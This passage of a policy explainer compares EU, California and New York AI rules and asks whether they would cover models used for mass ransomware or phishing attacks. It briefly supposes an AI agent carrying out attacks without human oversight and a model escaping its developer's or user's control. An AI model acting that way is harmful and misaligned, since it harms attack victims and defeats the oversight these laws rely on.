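The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from very capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public safety or society. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

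A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks they must consider, and describes it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making attacks much easier for newcomers and increasing their scale. A developer that signed the code could therefore not easily ignore a model that automated thousands of extortions. It is doubtful whether the description covers a model that only saved an existing gang some time. Small models often fall below the computing threshold, but small open-weight models were enough for the German phishing trial.

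California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, has a narrower scope. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or the incident meets another of the law's criteria, such as the model escaping its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on very large harms.

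The 10,000 ransomware attacks in the earlier example would each do $500,000 of damage, far below California's limit, though the total would be $5 billion. Even a $1 billion attack might not count if a criminal had closely supervised the agent. The European rules could cover the smaller attacks if regulators treated them together as one large-scale risk of the model.

Neither the European nor the Californian law can undo the release of an open-weight model. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model from the market, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.
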